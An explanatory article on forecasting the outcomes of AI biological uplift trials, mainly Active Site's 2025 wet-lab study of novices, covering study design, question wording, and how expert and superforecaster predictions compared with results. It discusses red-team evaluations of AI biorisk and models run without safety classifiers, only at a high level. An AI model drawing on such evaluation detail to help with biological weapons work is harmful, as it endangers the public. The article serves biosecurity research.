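# Forecasting the results of AI biological uplift studies before they are known

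## What an uplift study measures and why people forecast its result

An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with access to AI than with the internet alone. In biology, the participants are often novices with little or no hands-on laboratory experience. The worry behind the studies is that large language models, the systems that power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help someone make a biological weapon who couldn't have made one otherwise. A careful study takes months. Some researchers use that time to ask other people to predict the result, then score the predictions once the result is known.

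The main case is a laboratory trial run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions of its outcome for the Forecasting Research Institute and reported them in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The result surprised most of the biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters they asked. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments.

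### Counting uplift

A hypothetical trial randomly assigns 200 novices to two arms of 100. People in the internet-only arm can use search engines, online videos and reference sites. Those in the AI arm can use all of these and AI models. Both arms get the same laboratory tasks and the same number of weeks. At the end, 10 people in the internet-only arm and 20 in the AI arm have met the success criteria.

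The completion rates are 10% and 20%. One way to state the uplift is as a difference: 20 minus 10, or 10 percentage points. Another is the risk ratio, the completion rate in the AI arm divided by the rate in the internet-only arm, which here is 2. ("Risk" is a leftover from medicine, where the outcome under study is often an illness. Here it only means the chance of finishing.)

It matters whether people quote the ratio or the difference between the two success rates. If 1 person in a hundred had succeeded with the internet and 2 with AI, the ratio would be 2, but the difference would be one percentage point, or a single participant. If 60 had succeeded with the internet and 70 with AI, the difference would be 10 points, but the ratio only about 1.17. So "AI doubles the success rate" means little without the internet-only rate. The ratio is also capped for skilled people, since a group that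 succeeds 60% of the time without AI can't improve by a factor of more than 1.67. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 paper, makes the related point that states may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, though even a modest gain could matter more in their hands.

Participants are assigned at random so that the groups differ only in their access to AI. If people chose their own group, the more motivated ones might all choose AI, and researchers could not separate the effect of motivation from the effect of AI. Both groups can use the internet because a would-be attacker already has it. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) use the term "marginal risk" for the increase in risk that a model brings over existing tools. They fault an early classroom study in which students used chatbots to plan an attack, because no group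 tried the same task with the internet alone.

Keeping the internet-only arm free of AI is hard because search engines now show AI summaries and participants can use a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests of AI models, lists both problems. Either one would help participants in the internet-only arm and could make the uplift look smaller than it is.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects competing definitions of "uplift". The policy institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, with no human involved. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, says "real uplift" occurs when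 AI makes an untrained person competent at a complex technical task. By that standard, AI that helps someone get from the first step of a six-step procedure to the fourth has produced no real uplift. In the two-arm sense used here, whether that progress counts depends on what the trial scores. The AI arm can also do worse than the other arm, even though the word "uplift" suggests improvement.

### Laboratories, red teams and benchmarks

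A randomized laboratory trial puts both groups in a wet lab, where people physically handle biological materials, and checks whether they complete the work. In Active Site's trial, described in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, half the participants had the internet and the other half had the internet plus current AI models. Such a trial simultaneously measures how much the models can do and how well people can use them. A novice who doesn't know what to ask, or can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, may gain little from a very capable model.

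In a red-team study, people play attackers and experts grade the plans they produce. RAND ran one with 45 participants, some in teams with a language model and the internet and others in teams with the internet only. The assignment was random, so a red-team study can be as randomized as a laboratory trial, but its participants do no laboratory work. A plan that graders rate highly can still fail in the laboratory, and Peppin and colleagues stress that information is only an early stage on the way to an attack, before materials, equipment, hands-on skill and release.

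A benchmark, a fixed set of questions that an AI model answers alone, is the cheapest kind of test to repeat. Researchers mark the answers and often compare the score with that of human experts. Some benchmarks test textbook facts, while the Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting virology experiments. In a benchmark, nobody acts on the model's answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the Active Site trial, argues that benchmarks don't measure hands-on skill or whether a novice could have gotten the same answers from the model.

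As long as models did worse than experts, benchmarks could help rule out danger. One of the people who ran the trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that this stopped working once models overtook experts on most of these tests. A high score doesn't show whether a novice using the model could do the work. This is the reason to run trials, even though they are slow enough that four new frontier models came out during Active Site's.

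Some studies mix designs, for example by having novices use AI to answer benchmark questions on a screen. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) groups a classroom exercise, randomized red teams, on-screen studies and wet-lab work under the heading of uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing estimates from these different designs. That seems right, because a ratio of 2 for correct answers describes a different achievement from a ratio of 2 for finished laboratory work. A forecaster has to know which one the question is about.

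### The complaint that nobody can check the claims

All of these tests are proxies for real biological attacks, which almost never happen. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. With so few cases, she says, it is hard to know whether lack of knowledge is even what holds attackers back. People who study cyberattacks, by contrast, have a huge sample of successes and failures to learn from.

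Critics make two separate complaints about the claims that fill this gap. One is that the claims are vague. In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) reports having trouble getting effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that takes engineered pandemics very seriously, to say directly what the threat is. Thorstad is criticizing claims about the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse from biology in general, not claims about AI. These include the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 by 2100 for engineered pandemics.

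In a chapter of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), Alex John London calls a research community unhealthy when ambiguity keeps people from telling rival claims apart in terms that they can test. His example from AI is the phrase "emergent abilities", which researchers apply to skills that appear as models grow. The phrase could mean only that nobody can predict how well a larger model will do on a new task. On that reading, a model repackages what is already on the internet. The phrase could also mean that models develop new inner capacities, such as an ability to reason about biochemistry, and so might do something unprecedented, such as devise toxins that humans currently can't. Two people can use the phrase, disagree completely about the danger, and never find a test that would distinguish their views.

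Some of the vagueness is deliberate, because specialists fear that spelling out a threat would help someone carry it out. But one of the biosecurity specialists in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* says secrecy leads people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and makes them doubt whether the worries are justified. The essay *Propaganda or Science* is an example of that scepticism. It checked the biological citations in a paper that argued for banning powerful open AI models, and concluded that the best of them relied on data that no one outside the AI company Anthropic could see, and the rest on one experiment without a control group.

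The other complaint is that nothing could ever prove the claims wrong. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's version, that a claim without testable hypotheses is closer to religion than to science. Andreessen was talking about AI destroying humanity, but the objection applies just as well to claims about biological attacks. A reader who commented on Thorstad's post replied that do-it-yourself biology in 2085 might be very dangerous even though there is no empirical support for that today, because 2085 hasn't happened yet. This is fair, but the inability to test such claims now is what frustrates the critics.

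Even a precise forecast of a rare event is hard to check. In an earlier survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts and top forecasters estimated the annual risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Suppose one expert says 1% a year and another says 0.1%, and a year passes without such an epidemic. The first expert gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second 99.9%, so it favours the second by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A reader who began evenly split between them should now lean 50.2 to 49.8 towards the second. After ten such years, the split would be about 52 to 48. If neither expert's figure changed, the odds would take some 250 such years to reach ten to one.

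Suppose the same two experts disagree about a trial with 100 people in its AI arm. One expects 10% of them to finish, the other expects 30%, and 12 people do. If we treat both forecasts as exact rates, that result is more than 7,000 times more likely under the 10% forecast. Real forecasters give ranges, which makes the factor much smaller, but the result still arrives within months and can clearly contradict a forecast. It doesn't settle the risk of an attack, though. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes the link between AI's scores on biological tests and actual risk to society as unclear, and a trial with novices only partly clarifies it.

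### What an advance forecast is for

The first reason to forecast a study's result is to keep a record of what people believed. Once a result is out, it tends to look obvious. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes how this hindsight bias makes it hard for researchers to report truthfully what they had expected. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, point out that scientists often judge a new result by how surprising it is, yet have no systematic procedure for recording their views beforehand.

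A record of forecasts matters most for a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference between the study's arms (which doesn't prove that there is no difference). Journals are reluctant to publish null results, and readers tend to find them uninteresting. Eva Vivalt argues in The Conversation that advance forecasts can make them interesting, because a null result may contradict what everyone assumed. For example, a finding that AI made no significant difference would be news if most experts had predicted a large one.

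Collecting forecasts from people with different kinds of knowledge also shows who predicts well. Virologists know the bench work, though they may not remember what it was like to learn it. Biosecurity experts think about who might misuse biology and what obstacles they would face. Superforecasters usually know less about both subjects, but they have a record of making sensible numerical estimates on unfamiliar questions.

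*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of an earlier forecasting tournament, found that superforecasters generally gave lower chances of biological catastrophe than the biorisk experts did, although those experts were not a representative sample of their field. Nobody can yet say which group was closer. A trial lets both groups check their forecasts against a result. It also bears on a dispute among specialists about how much of laboratory work is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and can't easily get from text. There has been almost no evidence about which group is right about catastrophes, and accurate forecasts of a trial would provide some, though not proof.

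The third use is to show how much a result should change minds. If AI doubles the completion rate, someone who expected it to double has little reason to revise their views, while someone who expected a fivefold increase has much more reason to. But a person can be badly wrong about a trial and still think it has little to do with real attacks. So Parry and colleagues also asked for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given on the assumption that some other result has occurred. Respondents said in advance how likely a large human-caused outbreak would be under different trial results.

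Someone who writes down early what a bad result would mean will find it harder to dismiss one later. This is useful because policymakers, as Vivalt and Aidan Coville found, are generally more receptive to good news than to bad and tend to ignore the uncertainty in research results.

Someone first writes a question that the trial can answer and sets the rule for deciding the answer. Forecasters respond with several values and the probability that the outcome will fall below each one. When the trial ends, the rule determines the answer, and a formula is used to score the forecasts. After seeing the result, the forecasters estimate the risk of an outbreak again.

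## Writing a question that an uplift study can settle

A forecasting question about an uplift study should be worded carefully enough that two people who read the study get the same answer, even if they disagree about what the study means for biosecurity. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish of cultured animal product for less than $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because nobody had defined "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to step in.

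The forecasting platform Metaculus wants questions about well-defined facts, not opinions. Its *Question Approval Checklist* includes a check that the headline doesn't claim more or less than the resolution criteria, the rule that decides the answer. For Active Site's trial, "Will AI help novices build a virus?" would fail that check because participants did the three core tasks as separate exercises and never had to join them into one working process.

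### The parts of a question

A question about novices needs to include the study's entry rule, because "novice" can mean a history student or a biology student who has barely been in a laboratory. Active Site's trial (Hong and colleagues) accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and half of the participants came from the biological sciences. Amazon's study of attack plans, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, required its biology participants to have passed at least one college biology course. The history student could have joined Active Site's trial but probably not Amazon's study.

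Naming the AI models is harder, because companies release new ones during a trial. The AI arm of Active Site's trial began on June 26, 2025 with the models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered. Participants in that arm got GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. The version can matter a lot. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

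The question should also specify whether the models have safeguards. AI companies use programs called safety classifiers to screen conversations for dangerous content, but Active Site's participants used the models without them. Parry and colleagues describe this slightly differently, saying that some relevant models had their safeguards removed. A forecaster who pictured an ordinary public chatbot, which might refuse to answer, would reasonably expect less help from it.

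An "internet only" comparison arm has to exclude AI search summaries as well as chatbots. Active Site blocked both, and 4 of the 76 people in its internet-only arm still reported using AI occasionally. Leaving those four out of the analysis didn't change the conclusions, but question writers should specify how much AI use in this arm is acceptable.

The number of attempts allowed can change the answer. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with five people in each arm, three people in the AI arm and one in the internet-only arm finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, four people in the AI arm had finished. The paper reports that one more person succeeded in the internet-only arm, which makes two, but then gives the total as three. The risk ratio is therefore 3 after one attempt and either 2 or 1.33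 after two. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so someone counted as finishing may have had help. A question about the completion rate has to specify how many attempts and hours people get and how much help they can receive.

How a question resolves can also depend on how the analysis treats people who drop out. Hong and colleagues' main analysis covers all 153 people and counts those who left as not having finished, while a second covers only the 128 who attended nearly every session. On the cell culture task, 69% of the AI arm and 55% of the internet-only arm succeeded in the main analysis, with a p-value of 0.059. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if AI made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Among the regular attenders, the rates were 80% and 63%, with a p-value of 0.025. "Will AI significantly improve cell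 culture?" therefore resolves no under the main analysis and yes under the second.

Finally, the question has to specify the document that settles it. Active Site's public summary gives the main completion rates as 5% with AI and 7% without, for a risk ratio of 0.71. The counts in the paper, 4 of 77 and 5 of 76, give a ratio of 0.79. The summary also reports that the AI arm was ahead on 16 of 17 steps, while the paper reports 21 of 22.

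Later reanalysis can change the numbers much more. The paper recorded four people in the AI arm as asking for the wrong materials in one part of the cloning task. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that 27 had used a wrong combination. The counts differ because many people had asked for the right materials along with several wrong ones, and both are defensible measures of different things.

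### Which number to ask for

Parry and colleagues asked for the completion rate in each arm. This is a good basis for a question because it separates mistakes about how hard the tasks are from mistakes about how much AI helps, which a single number would not do.

Separate forecasts for the two arms don't show how the forecaster thinks their results are related. Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether the tasks will be easy or hard. If they're easy, the forecaster expects 20% of participants to finish with the internet and 40% with AI. If they're hard, the forecaster expects 2% and 4%. The forecaster is sure that AI will double the rate, but the separate forecasts would show only two wide, overlapping ranges. To find out what someone thinks about uplift, the organizers also have to ask for the difference or the ratio between the arms.

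When few people succeed, the difference in success rates is a safer measure than the risk ratio. Take two arms of 76 people, with 2 successes in the internet-only arm and 4 in the AI arm. The risk ratio is 2. With one success fewer in the internet-only arm it would be 4, with one more it would be 1.33, and with none it would be undefined. Each success changes the difference by only 1.3 percentage points. The Los Alamos researchers recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, since easy tasks leave no room for uplift to show. That makes sense for a trial, but it leaves so few successes in the internet-only arm that the ratio is unstable or undefined.

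Whether a result is statistically significant depends on the size of the trial as well as the size of the effect. This is a drawback of questions about significance, which are the most tempting to ask because the answer is a clear yes or no. The table gives the approximate chance of a significant result in four invented trials, using a one-sided test (one that checks only for improvement) at the 5% level.

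| True completion rates, internet only and AI | People in each arm | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 50 | 40% |
| 10% and 20% | 100 | 63% |
| 10% and 20% | 400 | 99% |
| 10% and 12% | 5,000 | 94% |

A doubling of the rate in the smallest trial is less likely to be statistically significant than a gain of two percentage points in the largest. Forecasters can also give the same answer for very different reasons. One who is certain that AI doubles the rate should give a 40% chance of significance for the trial with 50 people in each arm. Another might give a 37% chance to an effect so large that the trial is certain to detect it, and a 63% chance to no effect. Since the test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect, that forecaster should also say 40%. Both would get the same score whether or not the result is significant.

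The Los Alamos researchers argue that uplift studies shouldn't rely on statistical significance at all, because the participants vary too much and the trials will be too small. Question writers can leave significance out of the main question without accepting all of that argument. They can ask about it in a side question, provided respondents know the sample size and the test.

### Measured outcomes and graded plans

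The same researchers say that outcomes should depend as little as possible on an observer's judgment. Anyone can compare the number from a cell counter with the threshold, but the outcome for an attack plan is itself an observer's judgment.

Amazon's study shows how many grading details a question about graded plans would have to specify. Two technical and two operational experts scored each plan on an 11-point scale without knowing whether its author had used AI. If two scores were at least three points apart, another expert joined, and the researchers averaged the results. Their rule for material uplift required, among other things, a gain of at least 10% of the scale's range, which is one point. Two graders could therefore differ by two points, twice the minimum gain, without another expert joining.

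Averaging over dozens of plans evens out much of this, but it doesn't correct for a panel that is generally too generous or too impressed by fluent writing. A forecaster would have to predict how the graders will score as well as how the participants will perform. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success are projections, and no later measurement can show that a plan scored 7 deserved a 4. A question can still resolve on the panel's average, as long as its headline is about experts rating the plans higher and not about AI making attacks more likely to succeed.

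### When the trial changes

A measured outcome doesn't help if the researchers move the threshold, as Hong and colleagues openly did. They also changed who could go on to the later tasks. Participants first had to pass a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. So few were passing that on day 2 the team added an easier milestone. Anyone who reached it could move on, as could anyone who hadn't by day 10.

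The other big change was to cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. The team did this after the eight weeks were over but before unblinding, when researchers learn who was in which arm. They lowered the threshold because they had given participants only small volumes of a starting material, and they set the new one to match what their own staff could achieve.

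The milestone changed what people did, so it could affect forecasts for any of the later tasks, for all three core tasks together, and for how long people would take. It didn't change the pass mark for the warm-up. Nobody can work out afterwards how many people would have finished if the team had held them back, so forecast organizers can only accept such a change or annul the question (throw it out unscored).

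The new virus threshold changed only how samples were scored. It could affect forecasts of virus production, of the three-task completion rate in each arm, and of any difference, ratio or significance test based on them. But the researchers have a measurement for each sample and can count how many pass under either threshold, so a question can specify the original one.

Lowering the threshold can only have raised the completion rates or left them unchanged, because everyone who passed the original threshold would also pass the lower one. The amendment therefore can't explain why most forecasters predicted rates that were too high. But it could have changed the ratio between the arms. If 2 people in the internet-only arm and 4 in the AI arm pass a strict threshold, the ratio is 2. If 6 more people in each arm pass a looser threshold, the ratio falls to 1.25. The researchers didn't know who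 was in which arm, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favour one, but they could have changed the apparent uplift without meaning to.

Smaller amendments can matter too. Before anyone had submitted a sample, the team lowered a yield requirement in the cloning task because the supplied kit couldn't produce enough to meet the original one. It also replaced the planned z-test with Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small numbers of successes. Changing the test doesn't affect a forecast of completion rates, but it can change the answer to a question about significance. If 5 of 100 people finish with the internet and 12 of 100 with AI, the z-test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.04 and Fisher's test gives about 0.06.

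### Keeping the forecasts clean

A study's result can leak even if the researchers are blinded. Someone who assesses samples without knowing who used AI can still count the successes. If only 9 of 150 people have succeeded, neither arm of 75 can have a completion rate above 12%, and anyone who hears this has a large advantage over a forecaster who hasn't. Active Site first contacted the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, the same month as the last session on August 22, so its staff had already watched people struggle for weeks.

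The safest time to close the forecasts is before the first session, but forecasters then have to guess which models will come out during the trial. A later deadline can work if only the people who need the pooled counts see them.

Biosecurity is a small field, so it is easy to recruit an insider by accident. Active Site's trial had ten advisers, and people from RAND, several AI companies and the biosecurity organization SecureBio helped with its design and operations. Parry and colleagues don't mention a rule for excluding insiders, although nothing suggests that any of them took part. A repeat of their forecasting study should exclude the trial's staff, advisers, funders and participants, and ask the remaining forecasters whether they have heard anything about the results.

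All remaining respondents should get the same information about the tasks, thresholds, models, hours and number of participants. It's less clear whether they should also see the trial team's expectations. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish all three tasks, and respondents who saw those figures might have stayed close to them. Even a neutral-sounding warning could change their forecasts. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* reports an experiment on whether people change their forecasts when they learn that a trial may produce insignificant results. Either way, the organizers should publish the exact text that respondents saw.

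Financial incentives may make little difference to forecasts. Schaak and colleagues, who studied expert predictions in research on attitudes to risk, found that neither a prize for the best prediction nor payments for accuracy made a significant difference. Prizes can also encourage dishonest forecasts. *Best practices for question writing* lists "non-incentive compatible" questions, where a forecaster can gain by not giving an honest answer, among the common failures. A single prize for 77 people creates this problem, because an extreme forecast has a better chance of coming first than a sensible one that dozens of others share. A modest fee for everyone, plus a bonus under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, avoids it.

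### Studies that nobody publishes

"Will an AI company report significant uplift in 2027?" is a much worse question than one about a single known trial, because the company decides what to report. METR notes that developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. A company could run several quick studies in that time and announce only one.

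Amazon's paper is more open than most, but it doesn't name the model that the researchers tested. They found material uplift only for radiological weapons, changed the model, tested it again and reported that it no longer exceeded their thresholds. A question about whether "Amazon's model" gives uplift could resolve yes on the first test and no on the second.

Annulling the question when a study stays unpublished changes what forecasters should say. Suppose there's a 40% chance that a company's study will find significant uplift, and the company always publishes reassuring results but publishes worrying ones only half the time. Out of 100 such studies, 60 reassuring and 20 worrying ones would be published, so the best forecast for a published study is 25%. A forecaster who answers 40% will look too pessimistic, even though 40% is right for all studies, published or not. If journals that prefer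 positive findings decided what was published instead, the best forecast would be above 40%.

The best protection against a question never resolving is to ask about a trial that its team has registered in advance, with a promise to give the counts to an outsider whether or not a paper appears. In case that fails, forecasters can also be scored on how well they predict one another's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Forecasters who used it were as accurate as others who were predicting outcomes that could be checked, and both groups beat a control group. The method would give people a reason to try hard even if the trial's results never came out, but it couldn't show whether the virologists or the superforecasters had been right, which was much of the reason for asking them.

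### A question for a repeat of the trial

Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial. Parry and colleagues have already asked respondents to imagine a repeat with the same design, tasks and sample size but updated models. A question about a real repeat needs more detail than that, and Metaculus recommends putting such detail in the fine print so that the question itself stays short. The dates below are only examples.

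*In the first repeat of Active Site's 2025 trial, what percentage of people in each arm will complete all three core tasks, and what will the difference be?*

Forecasters give five values for each arm's rate, and five for the AI arm's rate minus the internet-only arm's rate, which can be negative. In each set, the forecaster estimates a 5% chance that the outcome falls below the first value, and 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chances for the other four.

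1. The trial is the first one that Active Site registers as a repeat and starts during 2027. It randomly assigns at least 120 adults, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.
2. The AI arm has the internet and the leading general-purpose models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer on the first day, without safety classifiers. Models that the team adds later also count. If classifiers stay on, the organizers annul the question.
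3. The internet-only arm has no chatbots or AI search summaries. If more than 10% of its members report using AI for the tasks, the question still resolves on everyone, and the organizers publish the figure beside the answer.
4. The core tasks are cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, with the success thresholds in the protocol as it stands when forecasting opens. People have eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours, unlimited attempts and no technical help from staff.
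5. Everyone whom the team assigns to an arm counts, and people who drop out count as not finishing.
6. The organizers calculate the answers from the counts in the first full public report, never from rounded percentages. They accept the trial team's corrections for 90 days and ignore later reanalyses.
7. If the team changes a success threshold, the organizers use the counts under the original one. If those don't exist, they accept a change that the team made before unblinding and annul the question if it came later. Changes to who may start a task stand if they apply equally to both arms. Changes to the significance test have no effect.
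8. If the trial ends before the sixth week is over, the organizers annul the question.
9. Before forecasting opens, the team agrees to send each arm's counts to a named outside statistician within 30 days of unblinding. If no full report appears by December 31, 2028, those counts settle the question. If the statistician never gets them, the organizers annul it and publish the forecasts with the reason.
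10. Forecasting closes the day before the first session. Staff, advisers, funders, participants and anyone who has seen results from the trial can't take part. All forecasters get the same written briefing.
11. Three people with no role in the trial or the forecasts settle any dispute by majority vote, without seeing the forecasts, and publish their reasons.

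## What forecasters predicted for the Active Site trial and what happened

Active Site ran the original trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices from the Boston area, paid them by the hour and offered a bonus for completing the study. About four in five were undergraduates. Participants averaged 4.4 in the internet-only arm and 5.0 in the AI arm on a 30-point questionnaire about laboratory experience.

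All participants first took the same four-hour class on using AI models, which included advice on writing prompts and dealing with invented answers. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet-only arm. The internet-only arm couldn't use AI models for the next eight weeks, but everyone had taken the class, so the arms differed in access to AI and not in training.

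The trial's primary endpoint, the outcome chosen in advance as its main test, was whether a participant succeeded at all three core tasks: growing human cells over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate on its own. The liquid-measuring warm-up and a later exercise in measuring RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, didn't count towards the endpoint.

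Participants got a goal for each task and very little guidance. They had to find out which steps to follow, work out what the equipment did and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff taught them safety but not technique. The rules banned homework, and the team blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. The AI arm had that summer's leading models with the safety classifiers off, and its members sent an average of 23 prompts a day. The team supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, so in that respect participants had a much easier task than a real attacker would.

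Participants inevitably knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who assessed their work didn't. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the two arms' samples before anyone assessed them. In each arm, 64 people attended nearly every session, so there is no sign that people without AI got discouraged and left.

One of the three funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an AI industry group and might prefer a reassuring result. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Hong and colleagues also registered the trial before it began and wrote their analysis code before unblinding, which left little room to bias the main result.

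### The survey

Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. They don't give the dates, but they ran the survey after Active Site first contacted them in August 2025 and before February 18, 2026, when Hong and colleagues quoted its overall medians in their paper. The laboratory work was over or nearly over by the time of the survey, and the AI models in the trial were already public. Respondents therefore had to predict only what novices would manage to do with that summer's models, not how good the models would be.

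The survey included 12 questions that could later be checked against the trial's results. The most important was what percentage of novices in each arm would complete all three core tasks. Parry and colleagues scored the answers as quantile forecasts, which give several values and a probability for each. Other questions covered outbreak risk and future repeats of the trial. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered a second survey after learning the results.

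Parry and colleagues don't reproduce the briefing that respondents read, and they don't mention any payment or prize for accuracy. The missing briefing matters more, because without it, it is hard to tell whether respondents misjudged novices or misunderstood the trial. A virologist who expected 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet may have overrated novices, or may have pictured them with a written procedure and the right materials in front of them.

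### Predictions and results

The table gives each group's median forecast, so half of the group answered higher and half lower. The differences and ratios are calculated from those medians.

| | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity experts | 10–20% | 20–40% | unknown | unknown |
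| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.33 |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.15 |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4** | **0.79** |

The biosecurity experts' median forecast was between 10% and 20% for the internet-only arm and between 20% and 40% for the AI arm. Parry and colleagues say only that this group's medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. These ranges follow from the notes to their survey, which give medians of 20% (internet-only) and 40% (AI) for the 47 biosecurity experts and virologists together, and 10% and 20% for everyone except the virologists. When two groups are combined, the combined median must lie between the two groups' medians. For the internet-only arm, the virologists' median was 30%, so the biosecurity experts' median must have been 20% or lower. The superforecasters' median was 8%, so the biosecurity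 experts' must have been 10% or higher. The same reasoning gives the lower limit of 20% for the AI arm, and the upper limit is the virologists' median of 40%.

The superforecasters' median percentages work out to about 6 people finishing in the internet-only arm and 12 in the AI arm. The actual numbers were 5 and 4. The superforecasters were almost exactly right about how novices would do with the internet, but they overestimated how much AI would help. The virologists' medians work out to 23 and 31 people, so they greatly overestimated how many novices would finish even without AI.

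Luca Righetti of METR, one of the trial's senior authors, says that people had disagreed strongly about how much novices could do unaided, and he counts settling this baseline among the trial's main benefits. Superforecasters and virologists did disagree, with one group's median forecast nearly four times the other's for the same people doing the same tasks with the same search engines.

### Who came closest depends on the measure

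The superforecasters were clearly the most accurate group at predicting completion rates, but they were only slightly more accurate than the virologists at predicting the difference between the arms. Their median forecasts for the arms were 8 percentage points apart and the virologists' were 10 points apart, while the actual difference was slightly negative.

The order is reversed on the risk ratio, where the virologists were closer. Their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the completion rate by 1.33, while the superforecasters' imply that it would double the rate. The observed ratio was 0.79. The virologists expected AI to produce more extra successes than the superforecasters did, 10 per hundred novices against 8, but their ratio was lower because they predicted a much higher completion rate for novices using only the internet.

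Another problem with giving the virologists credit for this is that the ratio of their median predictions can differ from the median of their individual ratios. Suppose one virologist predicts a completion rate of 15% for the internet-only arm and 40% for the AI arm, a second predicts 30% and 60%, and a third predicts 35% and 38%. The median predictions are 30% and 40%, as in the survey, which gives a ratio of 1.33. But the individual ratios are 2.67, 2 and 1.09, so the median virologist expects AI to double the completion rate.

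The ratio of a group's medians can also be higher than its median ratio. In an invented example, three superforecasters who predict 8% and 10%, 13% and 16%, and 5% and 20% have medians of 8% and 16%, which look like a doubling. Their own ratios are 1.25, 1.23 and 4, so the median ratio is only 1.25, and the superforecasters in this example expected less from AI than the virologists did. Ranking the real groups by ratio would require each person's own ratio, which Parry and colleagues don't report. The differences in the table have the same weakness.

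### How much nine successes can show

Only nine people in the trial finished all three core tasks, so the observed ratio of 0.79 is very uncertain. Its 95% interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Every forecast ratio in the table, including the trial team's own, lies inside that interval.

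The interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points. The superforecasters' prediction of 8 points falls just outside it, and the virologists' 10 and the whole sample's 15 fall further out. The two intervals are consistent, because doubling a completion rate of 6.6% would add only 6.6 points. The data are therefore compatible with a doubling, but not with the larger increase in successes that most forecasters expected.

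Results for the separate tasks give a fuller picture.

| Task | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in cell culture, though it fell just short of statistical significance in the main analysis.

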